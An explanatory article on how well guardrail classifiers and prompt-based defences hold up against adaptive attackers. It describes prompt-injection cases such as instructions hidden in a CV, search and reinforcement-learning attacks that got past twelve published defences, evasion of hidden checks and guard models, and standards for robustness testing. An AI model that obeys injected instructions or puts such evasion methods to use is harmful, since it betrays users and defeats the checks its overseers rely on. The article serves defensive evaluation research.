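# Can guardrail classifiers stop adaptive attackers, or only slow them down?

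## What is a guardrail classifier, and what would make it more than a speed bump?

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model that labels the text going into an AI system, the text coming out of it, or the whole exchange as allowed or not allowed. Companies place them around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to keep people from getting help with things like weapons or computer break-ins. The language model itself is usually trained to refuse such requests, but that training fails often enough that developers want a second safeguard. A prompt-based defence aims for a similar effect with fewer resources. Instead of running a separate detector, the developer adds protective instructions or markings to the text the model reads.

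Researchers disagree about how useful either is. Critics hold that both are only speed bumps, which delay an adaptive attacker but don't stop one. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes the attack until it succeeds. Defenders of classifiers reply that the best ones make attacks rare, hard to carry out and easy to notice, and that this is the security that matters in practice.

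### One request, from the user to the tool

A recruiter might ask an AI assistant to read a candidate's CV and email an invitation if the candidate fits the job. An input classifier can score the recruiter's message and the CV before the main model processes either. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses or sends the material to a slower, better check.

The software then joins the developer's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the text of the CV into one prompt. Prompt-based defences are applied at this step, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ones. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and instructs the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Neither produces a verdict that another program could act on, so both work only to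 the extent that the main model follows them.

Next, the main model writes its answer. The model's own refusal training acts at this point, and an output classifier can check the answer as it is being written. OpenAI describes a setup like this in the 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model). Some classifiers monitor the model during generation and can stop an unsafe answer midway. Other systems look for patterns across several conversations that can't be seen in any single message.

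The output check helps, though perhaps less than expected. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 4, a widely used open classifier, on jailbreak prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from the target model. The classifier missed 40.8% of these prompts at the input. At the output it caught only 13.7% of the ones it had missed, so about 35% got past both checks. The test used a fixed list of attacks, and nobody adjusted the prompts to beat the classifier.

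The last step is the tool call, in which a language model requests an action, such as sending an email, and ordinary software carries it out. An execution rail checks the request before the software acts on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of Astra, the company's flagship model, and automatically stop activity that may lack authorisation. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while tasks run through the API stop.

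A monitor of this kind is still a classifier and can be wrong. Mail software that accepts only addresses from the recruiter's list of applicants is a hard control, because it rejects any other address regardless of what text the model produces.

### Kinds of classifier

A *small fine-tuned text model* is a small language model that developers train further on labelled examples to sort allowed text from forbidden text. It runs separately from the main model and takes only text as input.

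A *large model used as judge* receives the policy as written instructions, along with the exchange, and returns a verdict. The developer can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, but every verdict requires a full run of a large model.

A *probe* is a small formula, usually linear, that turns the main model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) into a score. It needs almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but only someone with access to those activations can use it.

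Guardrails differ widely in how much time and computation they need. *GuardrailAgent*, which uses large models as judges, takes 6.8 seconds on average to check an input and 3.6 seconds to check an output. At the other end, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (word fragment). A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, some twenty thousand times as many.

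Each kind also ages differently. Fine-tuned classifiers need new data and retraining whenever the policy or the subject area changes, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) points out. A probe depends on the exact model underneath it. In its simplest form it computes a score

s(x) = w·z(x) + b,

where z(x) is the list of activations for the prompt x, rescaled to a common range, and w and b are numbers fitted on harmful and harmless examples. The system flags the prompt when s(x) exceeds a threshold. An update to the main model changes z(x), while w, b and the threshold stay as they were. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this case, and the failure in its title is that of the chosen balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

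Deployed systems combine different kinds of classifier. In Cunningham and colleagues' system at Anthropic, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe.

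### Who attacks, and what the harm is

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants help that the developer meant the model to refuse. The harm is usually the answer itself. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads while working for that user. The harm is an action or a leak, such as the assistant deleting a file or sending private data to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction.

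A CV sent to a recruiter can carry such an attack. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, one of its technical directors, gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. They continue a text one token at a time and have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He sees marking the data, training the model to rank instructions above data, and detecting injections as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

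People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) defines it as overriding the developer's instructions with untrusted input, so even an ordinary website user could be an injector. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. A figure for "prompt injection" can therefore describe quite different attacks, so it helps to check who the attacker was.

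A classifier can learn to recognize a forbidden subject, such as nerve agents, but an injected instruction to reschedule a meeting or delete a temporary file has no forbidden subject. It is a problem only because it came from someone who had no right to give it. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a detector could not catch them without also flagging a lot of harmless text. However, an injection needs a tool or a channel to do damage, and a developer can restrict those from outside the model. When the harm is an answer that the user reads on a screen, there is no later step to restrict.

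### Two error rates and a rare event

Attack success rate is the share of attack goals that attackers achieve within a stated number of attempts. If a filter catches 95% of attempts, the rate is 5% for a single attempt but 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, for 20 independent attempts. A real attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than that over 20 attempts.

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Developers often publish the share of all traffic that the classifier flags or refuses, which they can measure without deciding which exchanges were harmless. The two figures are nearly the same when attacks are rare.

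The table shows the problem this rarity causes for one classifier at three possible thresholds. The example is an invented service with 10 million exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000 is a real attack, or 100 attacks in total. The catch rates are also invented.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle: catches 95%, flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
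| Low: catches 99%, flags 0.38% | 99 | about 38,000 | 0.3% |
| High: catches 80%, flags 0.01% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |

At the middle setting, the classifier catches 95% of attacks and correctly passes 99.95% of harmless exchanges. Harmless exchanges so outnumber attacks, however, that more than 98% of flags are still false positives. Moving to the low threshold catches four more attacks but interrupts 33,000 more harmless exchanges.

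This is why developers tend to decide first how many refusals they can tolerate, then measure how much protection a classifier gives at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparisons so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They then ran their final system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a classifier's verdicts without affecting users, and it flagged 0.05%. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%, which they say limited its use.

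The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. At the middle setting, banning accounts at the first flag would remove about 50 innocent users for every attacker. A second automatic check barely affects an innocent user, so the threshold for triggering one can be much lower. OpenAI chose a response between these two for GPT-5.6. It made the cyber safeguards on Sol, the strongest version, much stricter than before, accepted that this would inconvenience harmless users, and let people in ChatGPT retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

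Another option is to focus on where attacks are more common. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary for cyber requests to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such accounts produce 10,000 exchanges and that 1 in 100 is an attack. The same classifier, at the middle threshold, then gives 95 true flags and about 5 false ones.

Repeated attempts also make attackers easier to identify. An attacker who needs 20 tries on average triggers about 19 flags, whereas an average harmless user would trigger one in 2,000 exchanges. This is the best statistical reason to think that a filter that misses some attacks can still expose the people who get through it. The argument is weaker if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts or practises elsewhere first. It is also weaker because false flags are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist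 doing legitimate work, for example, will trigger far more of them than the average user.

### What "secure" can mean

Under the strictest standard, a defence is secure only if no attack on it exists. Nasr and colleagues use a standard close to this. They measure a defence against the strongest possible attacker, who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and they say explicitly that they are not studying how hard a given defence is to break. They would accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day. No number of failed attacks can prove a defence secure under this standard, because one reliable attack would refute the claim. Their own attacks got past all twelve published defences they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time.

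A second standard is whether an attack takes more effort than it is worth to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues grant at the outset that no defence is perfectly robust. They report how many hours people needed to find serious weaknesses through red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its faults), and how many they found per thousand queries. These figures measure effort, but whether that effort is enough to make a system secure also depends on who is attacking. Thirty hours of work will put off a curious student but probably not a well-funded group. And if someone finds a method that works on most harmful requests in a field (a universal jailbreak) and publishes it, later attackers may need almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

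A defence can also count as a success if it reduces total harm, even though determined attackers still succeed. OpenAI argues this way when it writes that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the chain. David C sets a similar aim for prompt injection, where he thinks the best one can hope for is to make attacks less likely or less damaging. Evidence that a defence meets this standard is harder to get than evidence for the other two. A laboratory attack success rate can't show it, because that requires knowing how much harm occurs with the defence and how much would have occurred without it.

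Much of the disagreement over guardrail classifiers comes from applying different standards to similar facts. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conclude that the defences they tested are not robust. Yet they also call detectors a useful, if limited, part of a broader strategy, because detectors stop some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. That is a judgement about total harm, and most defenders of classifiers would accept it. The Anthropic team, meanwhile, concedes that nothing is perfectly robust, so it does not hold classifiers to the strictest standard. The remaining disputes are mostly factual: what resources a successful attack requires, whether attacks still require as much after one has succeeded, and how many attackers have those resources.

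The choice of standard should also depend on the harm. An assistant that sorts a company's email may suffer many small losses, and a defence that prevents most of them is worth having. Even there, David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. When an answer could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands, one successful attack might do more harm than the classifier prevented by stopping all the others. Judging the classifier by total harm is then close to applying the strictest standard, at least for attackers who could act on the answer.

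## What happened when published defences met attackers who adapted?

Designers usually check a new defence with a static test, which runs a fixed list of attacks collected without that defence in mind. Many published defences did very well on such tests. Nasr and colleagues took twelve of them, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one again, changing the attack until it worked or the budget ran out. They released the work as a preprint in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

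### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

Three of the defences are prompt-based: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which adds a protective string chosen by an optimisation program. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, retrain the main model to resist attacks. Four are separate detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check on the model and rely on the attacker not knowing its details.

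The study distinguishes three levels of access. With full access, an attacker can read the model's internal numbers and calculate which changes to a text would bring the attack closer to success. At the middle level, the attacker can send text to the system and get back scores, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible words. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output.

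All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposed some texts, tried them on the defended system, kept the most promising and used those to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways:

- *Gradient search* uses full access to calculate improvements directly. They tried it only on RPO.
- For *reinforcement learning*, they trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding the attempts that came closest. The model had no safety training, and they gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each attack goal.
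- In *evolutionary search*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the best earlier attempts, eight at a time, while a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. The search stopped at 800 queries per goal.
- *People* attacked the systems in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

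Eight of the defences faced both the evolutionary search and the contest on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. In this test, a simulated assistant handles a user's messages, calendar and travel plans, and some of what it reads contains planted text meant to redirect it. The search used 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal.

The table shows the search results for seven defences that a developer can add to an existing model. The static column gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack template. The median covers successful searches only, and "tasks completed" is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the system still completed.

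| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
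| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

### Why protective instructions failed

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced Spotlighting as a "simple yet powerful" technique and reported that it significantly reduced attack success. Nasr and colleagues also found that static attacks had low success rates against prompt-based defences, as low as 1%, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

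The 1% is a best case, though, because it comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, MetaSecAlign let through only 5% of the static attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even in the static test. The median successful search took 14 queries with Spotlighting and 13 with no defence.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception. Spotlighting cut the search's success on it from 75% to 47%, which doesn't fit well with the authors' summary that prompt-based defences add no robustness. They expect that a bigger budget, such as several parallel searches per goal, would raise success on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

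Protective instructions are weak because they are just more text in the prompt, which the model has to weigh against the attacker's text. The attacker can keep rewriting while the developer's wording stays fixed. A defence can also do well against a fixed set of attacks without making the model any better at distinguishing whose instructions to follow. Google tested a version of Spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters into an untrusted email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly because the markers broke familiar attack phrases into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. Nasr and colleagues tested a different version, with delimiters, so Google's explanation may not apply directly to their result.

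*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) describes how RPO's protective string was optimised against a simulated adaptive attacker, which applied or generated jailbreaks against each version of the string. Nasr and colleagues still got past the defence. Simulating an attacker can prepare a defence only for the kinds of attack the simulation produces.

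### Why training on known attacks failed

The retrained models did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded about 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ.

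All three models were trained on examples of attacks, and their designers hoped the training would generalise to new ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that ordinary machine learning can tolerate some failure to generalise, because partial success is still useful, but an attacker looks for the cases the training missed. They saw the same problem years earlier with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images failed quickly. Training that generated new attacks against the model at every step did help, but only against the kinds of attack it used.

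Training slowed the search somewhat. The median successful search took 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B, the model MetaSecAlign is built on, and 37 against MetaSecAlign itself. The 23 extra queries are not much of an obstacle for a program that sends them automatically.

In a 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues cite the search attack, accept its result and write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Their own gradient attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 98% against the undefended model. That is a real reduction, though on a different benchmark, and the rate is still far above the 2% in the static test. An earlier related paper, *SecAlign* (2024), claimed strong security even against optimised attacks but declined to call the method a standalone solution. Chen and colleagues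 now point to newer training methods aimed at adaptive attacks.

### Why detectors failed

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search succeeded at least about 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Contest participants produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors, including 123 injections that worked under the strictest setting.

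The detectors missed many injections because the text looked harmless out of context, and a stricter threshold would have flagged ordinary messages as well. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, seems to have had a similar problem with false positives. With it in place, the assistant completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to a false positive rate that a business could accept. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and gave less protection.

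Their concession that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks holds better for some products than for others. PIGuard completely stopped the standard attack template with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Protect AI halved the template's success rate. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly changed that rate, although the template is public and very unsophisticated.

Nasr and colleagues also say that stacking detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, though their data show that layers can force attackers to put in some extra effort. The search beat undefended Llama 3.3 70B every time, with a median of 14 queries. Against MetaSecAlign with PIGuard in front of it, the search succeeded 64% of the time, with a median of 93 queries. That combination completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, so it is hardly practical.

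Other teams found similar weaknesses in other detectors. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detection products, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Simple changes to how an attack was written evaded some of them up to 100% of the time, though results varied widely between products. Most of the researchers work at Mindgard, a security company. They counted an attack as successful if the detector let it through, whether or not it would have worked on the main model.

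Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, got five newer guard models to assess a harmless text instead of the harmful one, or to fail in related ways. Against each guard, Kanwat found a type of attack that got at least 93% of previously flagged items through. Retraining one guard cut the success rate of such attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, even for variants left out of the training. But a search guided by the retrained guard's own score still got 47 of 50 items through. Retraining therefore worked against the listed types of attack but mostly failed once the attacker could search beyond them. These figures, too, measure only whether attacks got past the guard.

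### Why hidden checks failed

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a small secret task along with the untrusted text. If the detector fails to complete the task, the system flags the text, because the failure suggests that the text has hijacked the detector. The designers trained the detector against simulated adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. MELON runs the main model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text, so the system flags it.

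Each check relies on injections having a particular detectable feature. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack found texts that passed the check and still redirected the main model, which then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker model's early attempts all failed, so a test that stopped there would have made the defence look sound. Then a few attempts partly succeeded, and the attacker model quickly refined them.

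MELON relies on the injected text having the same effect in both runs, which nothing guarantees. With Llama 3.3 70B as the main model, the search had a 76% success rate without any knowledge of the defence, because some texts happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker knew MELON's design, which is public, the rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret had protected about a fifth of the attack goals.

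### People compared with the search program

At least one participant beat each challenge in the contest. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

That comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person was therefore roughly as good as the search, and the crowd was so effective because many different people were trying, as is also the case with attacks on a popular service.

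Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON apparently made the work much harder for people who had not been told it was there. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid for the shortest working text, so people who had found one kept sending variations. The success rate partly counts those variations, which makes it a poor measure of how hard a defence is to beat.

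### How far the results reach

Three of the four detectors were small classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model, and the PromptGuard model in the contest had 86 million parameters. Google does not publish the design of the fourth, Model Armor. The classifiers Anthropic built for its own models are much larger and made for particular dangers, and they were not among the twelve. Kanwat's guards are also larger, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, so size alone evidently doesn't fix the problem. Still, nobody can infer the success rate against Anthropic's system from a test of PromptGuard.

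The search also had information that many real attackers lack. It received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the score showed when a failed attempt had come close. A commercial service may show only that it blocked a message. An attacker can partly get round this by practising on a detector that anyone can download. Hackett and colleagues used one open detector's scores to guide attacks on Azure Prompt Shield, which gives no scores. For prompt injections, this raised the success rate of seven of the eight techniques they tried, by about ten percentage points at most.

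Attackers had even more access in an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025). They got past eight defences for AI agents more than 50% of the time, but they had full access to both the defences and the models, and the models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters).

A limit stricter than 800 queries would have changed few of the results. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. But a real attacker may not be able to send even 50 queries and see what happens. A job candidate who hides instructions in a CV, for example, normally submits it once and doesn't see the recruiter's screen. To adapt, the candidate needs a copy of the same system to practise on, which is easy to get if the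 system is a common product and harder if the company built its own.

Success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences either, because the tests differed. Circuit Breakers was tested on requests for harmful content and PIGuard on instructions planted in a simulated office, with different attack programs. Even for a single defence, the success rate depends on the main model. The search got past PromptGuard 94% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% of the time with GPT-5 Mini, the same rate as against GPT-5 Mini with no defence. In the AgentDojo results, the choice of main model often affected the success rate more than the choice of defence did.

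The twelve defences don't include systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because most attacks in their chosen scenarios would have been certain to fail against them, though they add that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. Their results therefore concern defences that depend on a model judging or resisting a text correctly.

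### Later defences under the same kind of test

Later studies have mostly confirmed the pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the same defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with both fixed and adaptive attacks. It concludes that a defence chosen for its results against fixed attacks can fail once the attacker optimises against it.

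*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations by an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A secret is unusually easy for such code to detect if the developer already knows it, whereas harmful advice has no fixed wording to look for.

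A defence for medical AI systems had a more mixed result. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), several models work on a case together, and a checker compares each interpretation with the patient's observations. The paper first tests three fixed attacks written with full knowledge of the defence, each aimed at one of its steps. These succeeded in 19% to 52% of cases without the defence and in 3% to 14% with it. The researchers then used an attacker that knew nothing about the defence and saw only the system's final answer, but could keep adjusting. It succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases without the defence and in 27% to 35% with it. Here, being able to try again helped the attacker more than knowing the design. The defence still prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is better than most of the twelve managed, but roughly three wrong medical answers in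 ten under this attack is still a high rate.

The models themselves have also become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models against automated attackers, the strongest of which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon was also the most robust defender. Attacks on it succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% at the maximum budget, so the budget made a large difference. These figures are not directly comparable with the 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier, because few earlier attacks have code that others can run, which made it hard to compare the study's attack with them. In the 2025 tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a few dozen queries had usually been enough for an attack to succeed.

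## What must a test include before a claim of robustness counts?

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem years earlier. Changes too small for a person to notice can make these programs mislabel pictures. Many teams proposed defences and usually reported good results against the attacks known at the time.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of these defences from one leading conference. The standard attacks calculated which small change to a picture would most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made that calculation useless but left the errors in place, so they looked strong until somebody attacked them another way. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

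Designers then began to attack their own defences, but their tests could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they tried, even though the designers had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that adaptive testing can't be fully automated, because each defence needs an attack made for it. Even an honest designer can test badly, because someone who believes in a mechanism tends to attack the parts they were already worried about.

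Both studies followed a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Testers of AI defences likewise assume that the attacker knows the design. Designs become known through papers and former employees, and an attacker can learn a lot about a filter by watching what it blocks. A cipher's users can replace a stolen key in seconds, but the nearest equivalent for a classifier is to train a new one.

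The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must prevent, listing the safeguards, collecting evidence that they work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim of robustness. The evidence can include static tests, red-teaming and automated attacks. Its strength depends mostly on who attacked, what they knew and how long they kept trying.

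### Name the harm and the attacker

The institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards. For example, a rule against carrying out cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer should also say which attackers the requirement covers.

A defence can work against one harm and do nothing against another. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. In one scenario the attacker fakes a change to a paper's review scores to get the paper accepted, and in another it tries to extract a password. The defending models had no guardrail classifier.

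On six of the scenarios, the researchers tested a prompt-based defence, a paragraph telling the defending model to prefer the main task when later additions contradicted it. Successful attacks on the paper scenario fell from 13 in 45 runs to none, but the password attacks succeeded 18 times in 45 both with the paragraph and without it. The success rate across all six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%, which would misleadingly suggest that the defence helped protect passwords.

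Averages also hide differences between models. In a larger run with 60 attempts on each model, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the password 38 times and never accepted the faked scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the password 12 times and accepted the scores 47 times. A real attacker picks the target, so results for each harm are more useful than a single figure.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also recommends reporting separate results for each major deployment. A company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so results from testing the chatbot may not apply to the API.

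### State what the attacker knows and sees

Tests usually assume that the attacker knows the full design, but testers also have to say what the attacker sees after each attempt, because this can greatly change how many tries an attack takes. Suppose an attack needs two parts to work, and each has a 1 in 10 chance on any try. An attacker who learns only that the attempt failed must get both right at once, which takes 100 tries on average. If the attacker can tell from the replies that one part worked, they can keep it and work on the other, and the average drops to about 20. With three such parts, the average is 1,000 tries without that feedback and about 30 with it.

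Jain and colleagues measured something similar on three scenarios, giving attackers 15 attempts per run. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. Attackers without that record succeeded in none of their 36 runs.

Memory can help the defender as well. In the standard version of the benchmark, each attempt reached the defending model as a new conversation. When the model had the earlier rounds in its context, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, with the same instructions to the attacker. But anybody can open a new chat, so a developer can claim this benefit only if the deployed system links an attacker's conversations.

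Testers rarely have as much time as a determined attacker, but giving them an advantage can partly make up for that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, suggests giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the thresholds to make the system easier to attack.

### Fit the attack to the defence

A guardrail's score on public attack prompts can overstate its robustness, even against attackers who don't adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but judged only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. Young could not tell whether the model had seen the public prompts in training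 or had learned their style.

The public set contains 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10, so the two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable. This difference explains little of the drop, because Young's totals imply that the guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones.

The labels are a bigger worry, because part of the drop may reflect disagreement over what a guard should block. One of the new prompts that Young prints asks what protects against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and many developers would want a guard to allow that question. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

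A small drop doesn't by itself show that a guard is good. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it started at 56.2%. Young also didn't adjust any prompts in response to a guard's verdict, so this was a static test with new prompts. It gives a better idea of how the guards handle unfamiliar requests, but it doesn't test them against an attacker who keeps trying.

A test of robustness must include an attack that responds to the defence, and the quality of the attacker makes a large difference. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which teams submitted programs to attack the same underlying model. The programs' success rates differed by up to 23.3 percentage points. A developer who tested with one of the weaker programs would have overestimated robustness.

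Testers should try several attacks and report the most successful, because an adaptive attack may not be the strongest one available. When the defending model remembered earlier rounds, the researchers tried attackers with general instructions and attackers with instructions written for that situation. The tailored attackers succeeded in 14.8% of runs, compared with 31.5% for the general ones. The gap may be partly chance, as there were only 54 runs of each kind, but tailoring the instructions showed no improvement.

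The test should also include skilled human attackers. Jain and colleagues point out that a language model used as an attacker may refuse to write some attacks, and people can pursue those. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants as a group succeeded even in the scenarios where the search program had failed. It also helps if the attackers didn't build the defence. Google DeepMind plans to keep the red team separate from the developers so that they don't share blind spots, and the AI Security Institute recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess it.

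### Set a budget and report success along the way

No test can try everything, so a claim of robustness always rests on some number of attempts. Suppose red-teamers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a true chance p of success, the probability of this clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers who see no successes in 300 attempts can therefore rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who also has 300 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence could therefore block every attempt in the test and still be beaten by nearly every attacker with the same budget.

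The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Chance in 300 tries | Failed test attempts needed to rule out a rate this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 29,956 |

Even the bottom row is not very comforting for a popular service. If 100 attackers each make 300 tries, with a 0.01% chance of success per try, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 95%.

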